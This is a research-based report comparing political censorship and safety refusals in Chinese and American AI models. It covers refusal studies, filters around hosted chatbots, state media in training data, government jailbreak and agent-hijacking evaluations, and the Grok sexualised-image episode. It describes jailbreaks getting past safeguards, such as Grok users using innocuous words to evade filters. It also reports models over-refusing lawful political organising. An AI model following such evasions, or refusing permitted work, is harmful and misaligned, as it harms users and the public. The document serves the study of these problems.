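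In June the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. These totals include apps with no model of their own, such as tools for undressing people in photographs, so they don't show how many developers changed their training data.

Georgetown University researchers who translated SAMR's main standard are unsure how enforceable its stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. Their doubt seems most justified for training data, because an official can test a chatbot's refusals in an afternoon but has to rely on the company's own records to learn whether it rejected a forum with 6% prohibited content.

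In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation. A statute could make the pass rates binding and give annotators and testers the legal protection that the current standards lack.

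## Political questions that Chinese models refuse

Chinese standards specify which kinds of political question a chatbot must refuse, so researchers can ask such questions and count the refusals. They have found that Chinese models refuse many questions that American models answer. It is harder to tell whether a refusal comes from a filter around the model, from training the model to refuse, or from training text that censors had already shaped. Filters and refusal training are ways to comply with China's rules on chatbot output. Censored text can affect any model trained on it, including an American one whose developer has no duty to the Chinese government.

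### 145 questions, nine models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition in 2015. Each question began "Please tell me about" and named a subject, such as the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo, the Great Firewall (China's system for blocking foreign websites) or the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

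The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. The five American models were two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Pan and Xu asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, but completed fewer than 100 for Ernie Bot at some settings. They identified refusals by looking for short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot", a method that agreed with human judgment over 90% of the time.

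The table shows the results for questions in Chinese. The lengths come from the supplement to Pan and Xu's paper and leave out refusals. Ranges for a single model reflect different settings.

| Model | Questions refused | Average length of other replies (characters) | Completely inaccurate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 337 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | About 36% | 386–425 | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 244–251 | About 18% |
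| ChatGLM | 10% | 447 | About 8% |
| Five American models | 0–2.8% | 318–998 | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

The difference in refusals is large and clear, but the difference in reply length is weaker evidence because it comes mostly from GPT-4o. Excluding refusals, the Chinese models' replies averaged about 360 characters and the American models' about 510, or about 390 without GPT-4o.

A reply counted as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. Some of these replies disputed the question. One Chinese model responded that there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng, a well-known dissident, was a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, for instance by describing how the government manages the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall. One model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu treat inaccuracy as a sign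 of censorship because it keeps correct information from the user, but they acknowledge that a model may also produce false information because it has little information about a subject.

BaiChuan's low inaccuracy rate of 8% may be misleading. If that is a share of all its replies, including refusals, then about a fifth of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate.

### Other explanations for the gap

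Chinese models might refuse more often because their training data lacks the relevant information. Censors have removed a great deal of Chinese text about protests and dissidents, so a model trained mostly on Chinese text may have little to say about them. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English, because models can draw on uncensored sources in that language. The models refused less often in English, but the difference between a model's refusal rates in the two languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Gaps in Chinese text therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the Chinese models' higher refusal rate.

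Chinese models might also do worse because their makers have less computing power or customers with different tastes. If so, they should also do worse on less sensitive political topics. Pan and Xu chose 30 such questions, on subjects such as Mao Zedong and China's charity law, and confirmed that information about them was available on Baidu, the censored Chinese search engine. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions.

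This makes a general lack of ability an unlikely explanation, but it is a poor test of whether the models lack knowledge, because a topic that is easy to find on Baidu is probably also well covered in Chinese training text. Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases also included "I do not know", so a model that truthfully said it knew nothing about an obscure dissident could count as refusing. The comparison between languages is better evidence of whether the models lack knowledge.

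The timing also suggests that the rules may have increased refusals. ChatGLM, which refused only 10% of the questions, was the only Chinese model in the study based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The Chinese models released afterwards refused at least three times as often, while refusal rates among American models hardly changed. But this comparison relies on a single early Chinese model, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

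Pan and Xu say that their study cannot show that regulation caused the refusals. They observed finished models at one time and could not vary the law while holding everything else constant. Their case is still fairly strong, because the other explanations they tested don't account for the whole gap. But seven of the nine models date from 2023 and the other two from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models people use now.

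### Models from 2026

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It first examined whether Chinese models are especially strict about politics or strict in general, using 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections and censoring the press, and 58 non-political requests of similar severity.

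The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests. But with only four models from each country, this could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them produce a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). The difference also vanished when Liu and colleagues left out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini.

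Their second experiment is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some only involved expressing an opinion, such as a statement about a government policy, while others involved organising people, such as a petition campaign. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Every request came in three versions that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. One version was set in Beijing and Shanghai, one in Washington and Atlanta, and one in the invented towns of Kingsport and Fairhaven.

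The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. General caution cannot explain this, because the activity was the same in all three places. Refusals also depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it criticised the government. The models were more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people, even when the purpose was to support the government peacefully.

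This resembles how China censors social media. Jennifer Pan found in earlier research with Gary King and Margaret Roberts that censors leave up a lot of harsh criticism but remove posts that could bring people together to act. The models were less selective and also refused some criticism that involved no organising. They could tell the two kinds of request apart when asked to classify them, so the refusals did not come from confusion. Liu and colleagues suggest that because a company can get into trouble for a forbidden answer, refusing too much makes more commercial sense than copying the state's finer distinctions.

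When the requests were in Chinese, the models refused openly less often and deflected more often, for example by giving an unhelpful reply. A study that counts only open refusals in Chinese will therefore underestimate how often these models withhold help. Liu and colleagues caution that their experiments show which requests a model treats as sensitive, but not whether Chinese regulation is the cause.

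American models can also refuse to criticize China's leaders while agreeing to criticize others. Osmonbekov (2026), in the *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a test by the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions. From Australia, the Board asked ten models, nearly all of them American, for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests for political material.

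Chinese rules on model output did not apply to an American company answering a user in Australia, but some American models' refusals apparently reflected foreign speech laws anyway. One refusal from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, included the claim that criticising leaders could be illegal in China. A model's refusal to answer a request about China is therefore weak evidence of the influence of Chinese regulation unless one also knows how models from other countries respond to the same request.

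### Blocking in the service around the model

Researchers who only read a chatbot's replies cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, found a way to distinguish the two by decrypting the traffic reaching their own browser. A chatbot's website sends the user's question to the company's servers, which may search the web and then return the model's reply in small pieces. The decrypted traffic included replies that the website later hid, as well as error codes from the filters.

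In March 2025, researchers tested the websites of five Chinese services with 80 sensitive questions. They asked each question in English, in the simplified Chinese used on the mainland and in the traditional Chinese used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and repeated each version five times. The table shows how many questions each service blocked at least once.

| Service (company) | English, of 80 | Simplified Chinese, of 80 | Traditional Chinese, of 80 |
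|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 59 (74%) | 61 (76%) | 66 (83%) |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 (46%) | 39 (49%) | 41 (51%) |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 28 (35%) | 30 (38%) | 30 (38%) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 (20%) | 24 (30%) | 22 (28%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 (4%) | 5 (6%) | 6 (8%) |

All five companies operate under the same Chinese rules, but Baidu blocked 13 times as many questions as ByteDance did. The law evidently leaves companies a lot of room to decide how to comply, or how much risk to take.

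The services blocked questions at three stages. Some filters acted on the question before the model saw it, and these were very consistent. Four of the services stopped the same questions on every attempt, including one about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes stopped after searching the web but before replying. All five services could also block a reply while the model was writing it or afterwards.

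The blocking of replies was much less predictable, because it depended on the model's wording. Of the 349 questions that had at least one reply blocked, only 29 had replies blocked on all five attempts. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model named Xi Jinping, but the website then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content.

In such cases the model generated an answer and the company's filter blocked it. This was the usual pattern at two services, accounting for 79% of Baidu-Chat's blocks and 62% of DeepSeek's. Refusals by the models were rare. In 1,200 attempts, DeepSeek's filters intervened 230 times and its model refused 36 times. Kimi's filters intervened 384 times and its model refused eight times. The models were also inconsistent, on average refusing a question in only three of five attempts.

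Filters cannot help a company pass China's content test. However, a model that passes may still give some prohibited answers, which may be why companies also add filters.

Ablove and colleagues also found the same filters outside China when they ran tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, where the Interim Measures do not apply. Identical refusals in several countries are therefore not a reliable sign that a model lacks training data.

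### What a downloaded model still refuses

Ablove and colleagues note that the filters they studied are absent from the open-weight versions that several Chinese companies publish. Any refusals in a downloaded copy must therefore come from the model itself.

*R1dacted* (2025) describes a large set of political prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censors and other models answer. According to the paper, this censorship probably results from DeepSeek's choices in training or alignment (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour). Liu and colleagues also found that the extra sensitivity to requests set in China appeared even among open-weight models.

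Nobody appears to have published refusal rates for the same questions on a hosted Chinese model and its downloadable copy. Figures from Ablove and colleagues allow a rough estimate for DeepSeek. On its website, the filters and the model together declined 266 of 1,200 attempts, or 22%. In about 143 of these, the model had begun to answer when the filter intervened, so a downloaded copy would probably have answered. In another 87, the filter acted before the model could reply, so the model's response is unknown. The remaining 36 were the model's own refusals. If the downloadable model behaves like the one behind the website, it would refuse 3% to 10% of the time.

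The downloaded copy could still give misleading answers. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post. Four replies cited his dismissal and reports of an affair, but one said he had not been dismissed and called his departure a normal rotation of officials. No filter produced that reply, and a count of refusals would not include it.

### Telling political refusals from safety refusals

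A model may refuse a political request because it is political or because it is harmful. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two reasons using PSP ("politically sensitive prompts"), a dataset of 3,600 requests. Half come from tweets that X had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia, some at a government's request and some for breaking X's rules. The other half come from a collection of prompts that are sensitive in China, which the researchers had a language model adapt to other countries. For example, a request about undermining the "One China" principle became one about challenging the European Union's authority over France.

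Yadav and colleagues then removed the possible harm from each request and kept only its topic. For example, they replaced a request for a strategy to promote Taiwan's sovereignty with one asking whether the model could answer questions about Taiwan's international recognition. If a model still refused, they counted the refusal as censorship, because the new request contained nothing harmful.

The table gives the refusal rates for both versions. Its last two columns show scores for requests about the United States and China. A lower score means more outright refusals.

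| Model | Original requests refused | Topic questions refused | Score, United States | Score, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 63.1% | 26.7% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (Alibaba) | 38.7% | 4.8% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 37.4% | 7.0% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B (DeepSeek) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
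| OLMo 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 21.0% | 2.2% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | 20.5% | 7.0% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Most refusals disappeared when the prompt contained only the topic, which suggests that they depended more on what the request asked for than on its subject. By this measure, GPT-4o censors slightly more than Qwen. Yadav and colleagues single out Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek model as applying censorship.

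The 26.7% refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B is doubtful. The model refused only 3.45% of all the topic questions, but the calculation excludes the 87% that received irrelevant or nonsensical replies.

The method can undercount or overcount political refusals. A model may agree to answer questions about Taiwan and then refuse the first one. It may also decline a topic for ordinary safety reasons, since some of the tweets had broken X's rules. The study deliberately leaves out softer kinds of censorship, such as selective or revised history.

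Yadav and colleagues report that Qwen's score falls from 0.71 for requests about the United States to 0.53 for requests about China, while Llama 3.3 70B's score does not change. They conclude that the country a request concerns does not affect refusals, but the drop in Qwen's score makes it hard to accept that this holds for every model.

The study tested DeepSeek's 70B "distilled" model, made by training Llama 3.3 70B on answers written by R1, alongside the original Llama model. The two therefore share the same original training text and differ in the later training DeepSeek added. Llama 3.3 treated American and Chinese subjects alike. After DeepSeek's training, the score for American subjects barely changed, but the score for Chinese subjects dropped from 0.84 to 0.74. Refusals of harmless topic questions rose from 0.9% to 11.8%, even though the model became less likely to refuse the original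 requests.

This is only one pair, and the study was not designed to compare them. But it suggests that a developer can pass on political refusals through training examples alone, without using a filter or removing any pretraining text. A company elsewhere that trains on a Chinese model's answers might unintentionally copy some of its refusals.

### Text that the state wrote or censored

Pretraining text could also shape political answers, and a limit on data collection would affect them through that text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this in six studies. They gathered about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or selected and looked for long matching passages in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn largely from the web.

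About 3.1 million of CulturaX's 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched official text. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached nearly 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not exclude official text just by blocking those sites.

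To test how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on news scripted by the state, another on other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then received the same standard post-training in English. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China and compared the answers with the original model's.

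After the model was trained on just 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but weaker. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model said China was a democratic country. The original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages both called it an autocracy.

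The experiment shows that training text alone can change a model's political answers, at least in a small model with little other Chinese text to outweigh it. But Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, not how often the model refused. They also added official text, whereas China's screening rules remove prohibited text. Removing criticism might have a similar effect to adding praise, but they did not test that.

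Commercial American models show signs of the same influence. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to political questions about China asked in Chinese and in English. They read the answers after translation, without knowing which was which, and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that were not about China. The researchers found a similar pattern with newer models in 2026. Across 37 countries, models also tended to favour a government more in the local language if the country had less press freedom.

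Official text may matter most in languages with little other writing online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a dataset of 118 million state media articles, such articles make up as much as 17.8% of Uyghur web data.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, looked for the effects of text that censors had altered or partly removed. They asked seven American models questions in simplified and traditional characters, keeping the wording identical. Most simplified text comes from mainland China, where censorship is strict, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional characters. The topics included censored keywords, political prisoners and, for comparison, ordinary nouns.

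When asked in simplified characters about the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in western China, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When asked in traditional characters, it described mass detention and genocide. Answers in traditional characters were generally more opinionated. The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish censored from uncensored Chinese writing. When the questions were in Chinese, the classifier rated answers in simplified characters as significantly more like censored text for four of the seven models.

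Refusals did not follow this pattern. The seven models together refused 9,835 times in traditional characters and 7,850 times in simplified ones, the opposite of what we would expect if censored text taught models to refuse. Most of that difference came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in simplified characters. Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, which is too loose a standard. The refusals don't support that explanation, although the differences in tone suggest that censored text affects what models say.

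A direct test of China's data rules would compare a company's models before and after it removed prohibited sources. At least one such comparison was possible. Pan and Xu quote the Cyberspace Administration's report on the 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, in which the agency said that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for web crawling. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of BaiChuan's models before and after the change. It would have to separate the effects of the new data from those of any new refusal training the company introduced at the same time.

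## Dangerous requests put to Chinese and American models

In most published comparisons, Chinese models comply with dangerous requests more often than American models do, especially when the tester disguises the request. The gap was very large in 2025, and at least one Chinese company has since narrowed it. Laws on political speech alone would not explain the gap, because nearly every country forbids helping someone break into a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon. Nobody designed these tests to find the cause, but their details make some explanations more likely than others.

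### The American government's test of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. The evaluation compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

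The testers used jailbreaking, which means wording a forbidden request to get past a model's safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models on requests about phishing, malware and other restricted subjects.

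NIST's announcement gives no rates for the same requests without a jailbreak, and those rates would help explain the failure. If a model refuses plain requests but complies with jailbroken ones, it was probably trained on too few jailbreak examples. If it complies with both, it probably had little refusal training of any kind.

An earlier test had produced an equally bad result. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco, which sells computer security, and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 failed to block any of them, while OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time. With only 50 prompts, R1's true failure rate could be as low as 94%, but that is still far above 26%. OpenAI had released o1-preview four months before R1 came out, so the gap can't be explained by R1 being an older model.

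### Chinese models in 2026

CAISI's later results are more mixed. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. They gave each model the requests without a jailbreak, and then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in both cases. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past the refusal often gained little.

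Thirty requests are too few to measure small differences. If a model complied with three of them, its measured compliance rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. The contrast with DeepSeek's 94% is much too large to be due to chance, although the two evaluations may have used different requests.

GLM-5.2 did worse on biology, answering sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI graded these answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so some of them may have been useless to an attacker.

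GLM-5.2 also refused none of ten tasks that involved writing a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Complying was not clearly a mistake, because the tasks included no malicious purpose and security researchers write exploits for legitimate reasons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave the model offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that it refused none of them. The wording of the tasks may also explain why SaferAI reached a harsher conclusion about the model.

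The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders.

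Chinese models have improved more clearly against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. In the 2025 test, agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow such instructions. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried in 2026 worked on GLM-5.2, though the American models held out longer against attacks that an automated system kept refining.

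Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.ai's own testing on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. CAISI had measured the previous version, GLM-5.2, at 21.4%.

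Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's new safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that had argued for releasing such models only to trusted defenders. A finding that a free rival is unsafe benefits Anthropic commercially and supports its policy, so independent replication would be very valuable.

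### The evaluators' interests and a test from Shanghai

CAISI is not neutral either. NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek report quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that it shows "American AI dominates". The government has since renamed the centre, and according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, called the DeepSeek report a "political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*.

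His criticism applies more to the announcement's language than to its numbers. CAISI has published favourable findings about a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, including its refusals of malicious requests and its resistance to hijacking. Researchers in China have also found that Chinese models are easier to jailbreak.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three American language models and two Chinese ones, first with standard sets of harmful prompts, then with known jailbreaks, and then with prompts in 18 languages. The study was led from Fudan University, a public university in Shanghai. The table shows the models' safety scores, where higher is safer.

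| Model (company) | Standard prompts | Jailbreaks | 18 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 91.6% | 54.3% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88.1% | 41.2% | 67.0% |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | 82.1% | 31.4% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 80.2% | 33.4% | 64.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 66.6% | 46.4% | Unclear |

On standard prompts, the American models averaged 82% and the Chinese models 81%. Under jailbreaks, the averages fell to 47% and 32%. With only five models, this is weak evidence of a national difference, because two models picked at random from the five would be the two lowest scorers one time in ten. The scores also include prompts on subjects other than crime and weapons, such as self-harm and privacy.

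Safety differed as much among models from the same country as between Chinese and American models. Grok was the least safe of the five models on standard prompts. On prompts that combined text with pictures, Qwen3-VL was the second safest, ahead of Gemini, both on standard prompts and under attack.

The language results are harder to interpret. Every model with a usable score did worse across 18 languages than on the standard prompts, but this difference can be attributed to language only if the prompts were otherwise comparable. Grok's language score is probably an error. Ma and colleagues report 45.97% for Grok on both languages and regulatory compliance, and they rank Doubao fifth of five on languages, which is impossible if Grok scored lower.

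An average over 18 languages also cannot show whether a Chinese model is safer in Chinese than in English. CAISI compared the two languages when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, but only on political claims. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Malware requests may not follow a similar pattern, because attack instructions are equally dangerous in either language, whereas political censorship differs between Chinese and English text.

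### Filters on one side only

In its tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, including any classifiers the companies run around them. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without added filters. This is a fair comparison of what criminals would face, since they can download GLM-5.2 too, but a poor way to compare how well each company trained its model to refuse.

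In the same report, CAISI measured the American models' full ability to write exploits by switching off their filters but leaving their refusal training in place. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, about twice GLM-5.2's score. In the test with Kimi K3, the leading American models, again without filters, completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the network attack. Refusal training may have stopped some attempts, but the models still did a great deal of offensive work. So the filters probably account for much of the difference between the two countries' products on cyber tasks with no stated malicious purpose.

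Baptista and Chen describe Anthropic's Mythos model as a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot restrict access in this way. UK AISI notes that open-weight release leaves developers with fewer safeguards, especially in fields such as cybersecurity, where the same skills serve attackers and defenders. Users can also remove a downloaded model's refusal training, so CAISI regards its results for GLM-5.2 as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

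Open-weight release does not fully explain the differences between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in the 2025 evaluation, is also open-weight. If the jailbreak test included it, it complied with at most 12% of requests, compared with at least 94% for DeepSeek. ByteDance keeps the weights of Doubao 1.8 private, yet Doubao had the lowest score under jailbreaks in the Shanghai test.

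### Money, legal priorities and data

Chinese companies may simply spend less on safeguards. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that DeepSeek gave up protections for speed because of pressure from the Communist Party. It may be right about speed, but a model's failures don't show whether the Party, the market or a small budget caused the hurry. Some Chinese labs certainly had less money. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, far below OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

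Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version of DeepSeek's model called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If Huawei is right, a Chinese team working under Chinese law could fix much of what CAISI criticised, so the original weakness probably came from DeepSeek's priorities.

Chinese law may have influenced those priorities. China's list of 31 risks has no separate entry for weapons or hacking, and a company might pass the official refusal test using only blunt requests. A model trained only for that test would do well on standard prompts and badly under jailbreaks, which is the pattern Qwen3-VL and Doubao showed.

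But American models show the same weakness without having to pass the Chinese test. Gemini's score fell by about 47 percentage points under jailbreaks, roughly as much as Qwen3-VL's, and GPT-5.2's fell by about 37. GLM-5.2 also fits this explanation poorly. It refused most malicious cyber requests, which are not on the Chinese list, so Z.ai evidently trained for more than the official test.

Limits on data collection are an even less likely cause. American developers can legally collect malicious code, and China's annotation standard lets staff write harmful answers as counterexamples. Secrecy laws restrict the most sensitive weapons information, but developers don't need that information to train a model to refuse requests for phishing emails.

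None of these studies isolates the effect of law or of restricted data, because each compares finished products that also differ in their makers, budgets, training text and filters. A better experiment would start with two copies of one open-weight model before refusal training. One team would train its copy on examples chosen to pass the Chinese assessment, and the other would spend the same amount on examples of cyberattacks and dangerous biology, including disguised requests. Researchers would then test both models with the same jailbreaks and no filters. They could probably run this experiment lawfully in either China or the United States, although a similar one on child abuse images would be a crime in most countries.

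## Grok's image editing and blocking by country

The effect of law is easier to see in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, than in comparisons between Chinese and American models. In January 2026, after users had made Grok produce sexualised images of huge numbers of real people, the social network X announced that it would block some of those images only where they are illegal. Grok would then refuse some requests in one country that it would fulfil in another.

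### The edit button

People can use Grok in three ways. Grok on X is a chatbot built into the social network, the @Grok account replies publicly to users' posts, and standalone Grok is a separate website and app. X and xAI, which then belonged to the same parent company, did not restrict all three at once.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline. Users could edit images through @Grok from about April 2025. In July, xAI introduced a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. Clicking it took users to the standalone website, and they could then post the result on X.

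Within days, users were asking Grok to undress people. xAI told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got past its safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss", which a filter looking for words like "naked" would miss. But many requests openly asked Grok to put a woman in a bikini. On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. X and xAI say they began investigating that day.

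### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. That is about 11,400 an hour over 11 days. A separate analysis of 24 hours on 5 and 6 January found about 6,700 an hour. At that rate Grok would have produced nearly 1.8 million images over the same 11 days, which matches another published estimate. The estimates may differ because the researchers defined "sexualised" differently, or because the hourly rate changed.

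AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, examined over 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. More than half showed people in minimal clothing. About 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes ordinary pictures as well as sexualised ones. Only 30 images showed young-looking women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

Children therefore appeared in about 0.8% of the sexualised images by the first nonprofit's estimate and under 0.3% by AI Forensics' count. Both figures rely on ages guessed from the pictures, and not every sexualised picture of a child legally counts as CSAM. Even so, adults were clearly the great majority of the people shown.

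Outsiders also could see little of what people made on the standalone site, because its images are visible to others only if the user shares a link. X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, but xAI had no reliable way to count images from standalone Grok. The Commissioner took no position on the total.

### Governments respond

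India's IT ministry acted early, ordering a review of Grok's technical and procedural controls that was due by 5 January, according to Cyber Daily. The ministry does not appear to have published a result.

Indonesia blocked Grok entirely on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X announced further safety measures, and Indonesia restored access on 1 February. Such a block also stops harmless uses of the chatbot, but it gives a company an immediate commercial reason to change its product.

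In Britain, Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The Online Safety Act limited the investigation because it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation. X remained within Ofcom's jurisdiction. In October Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children's access to pornography, because X had fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the rest of the case, on illegal content, as still open. A fine could reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

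California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. xAI had until 20 January to confirm that it had done so, according to Digital Policy Alert. Bonta was still seeking that confirmation in February, according to a Reuters article published in The Standard, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

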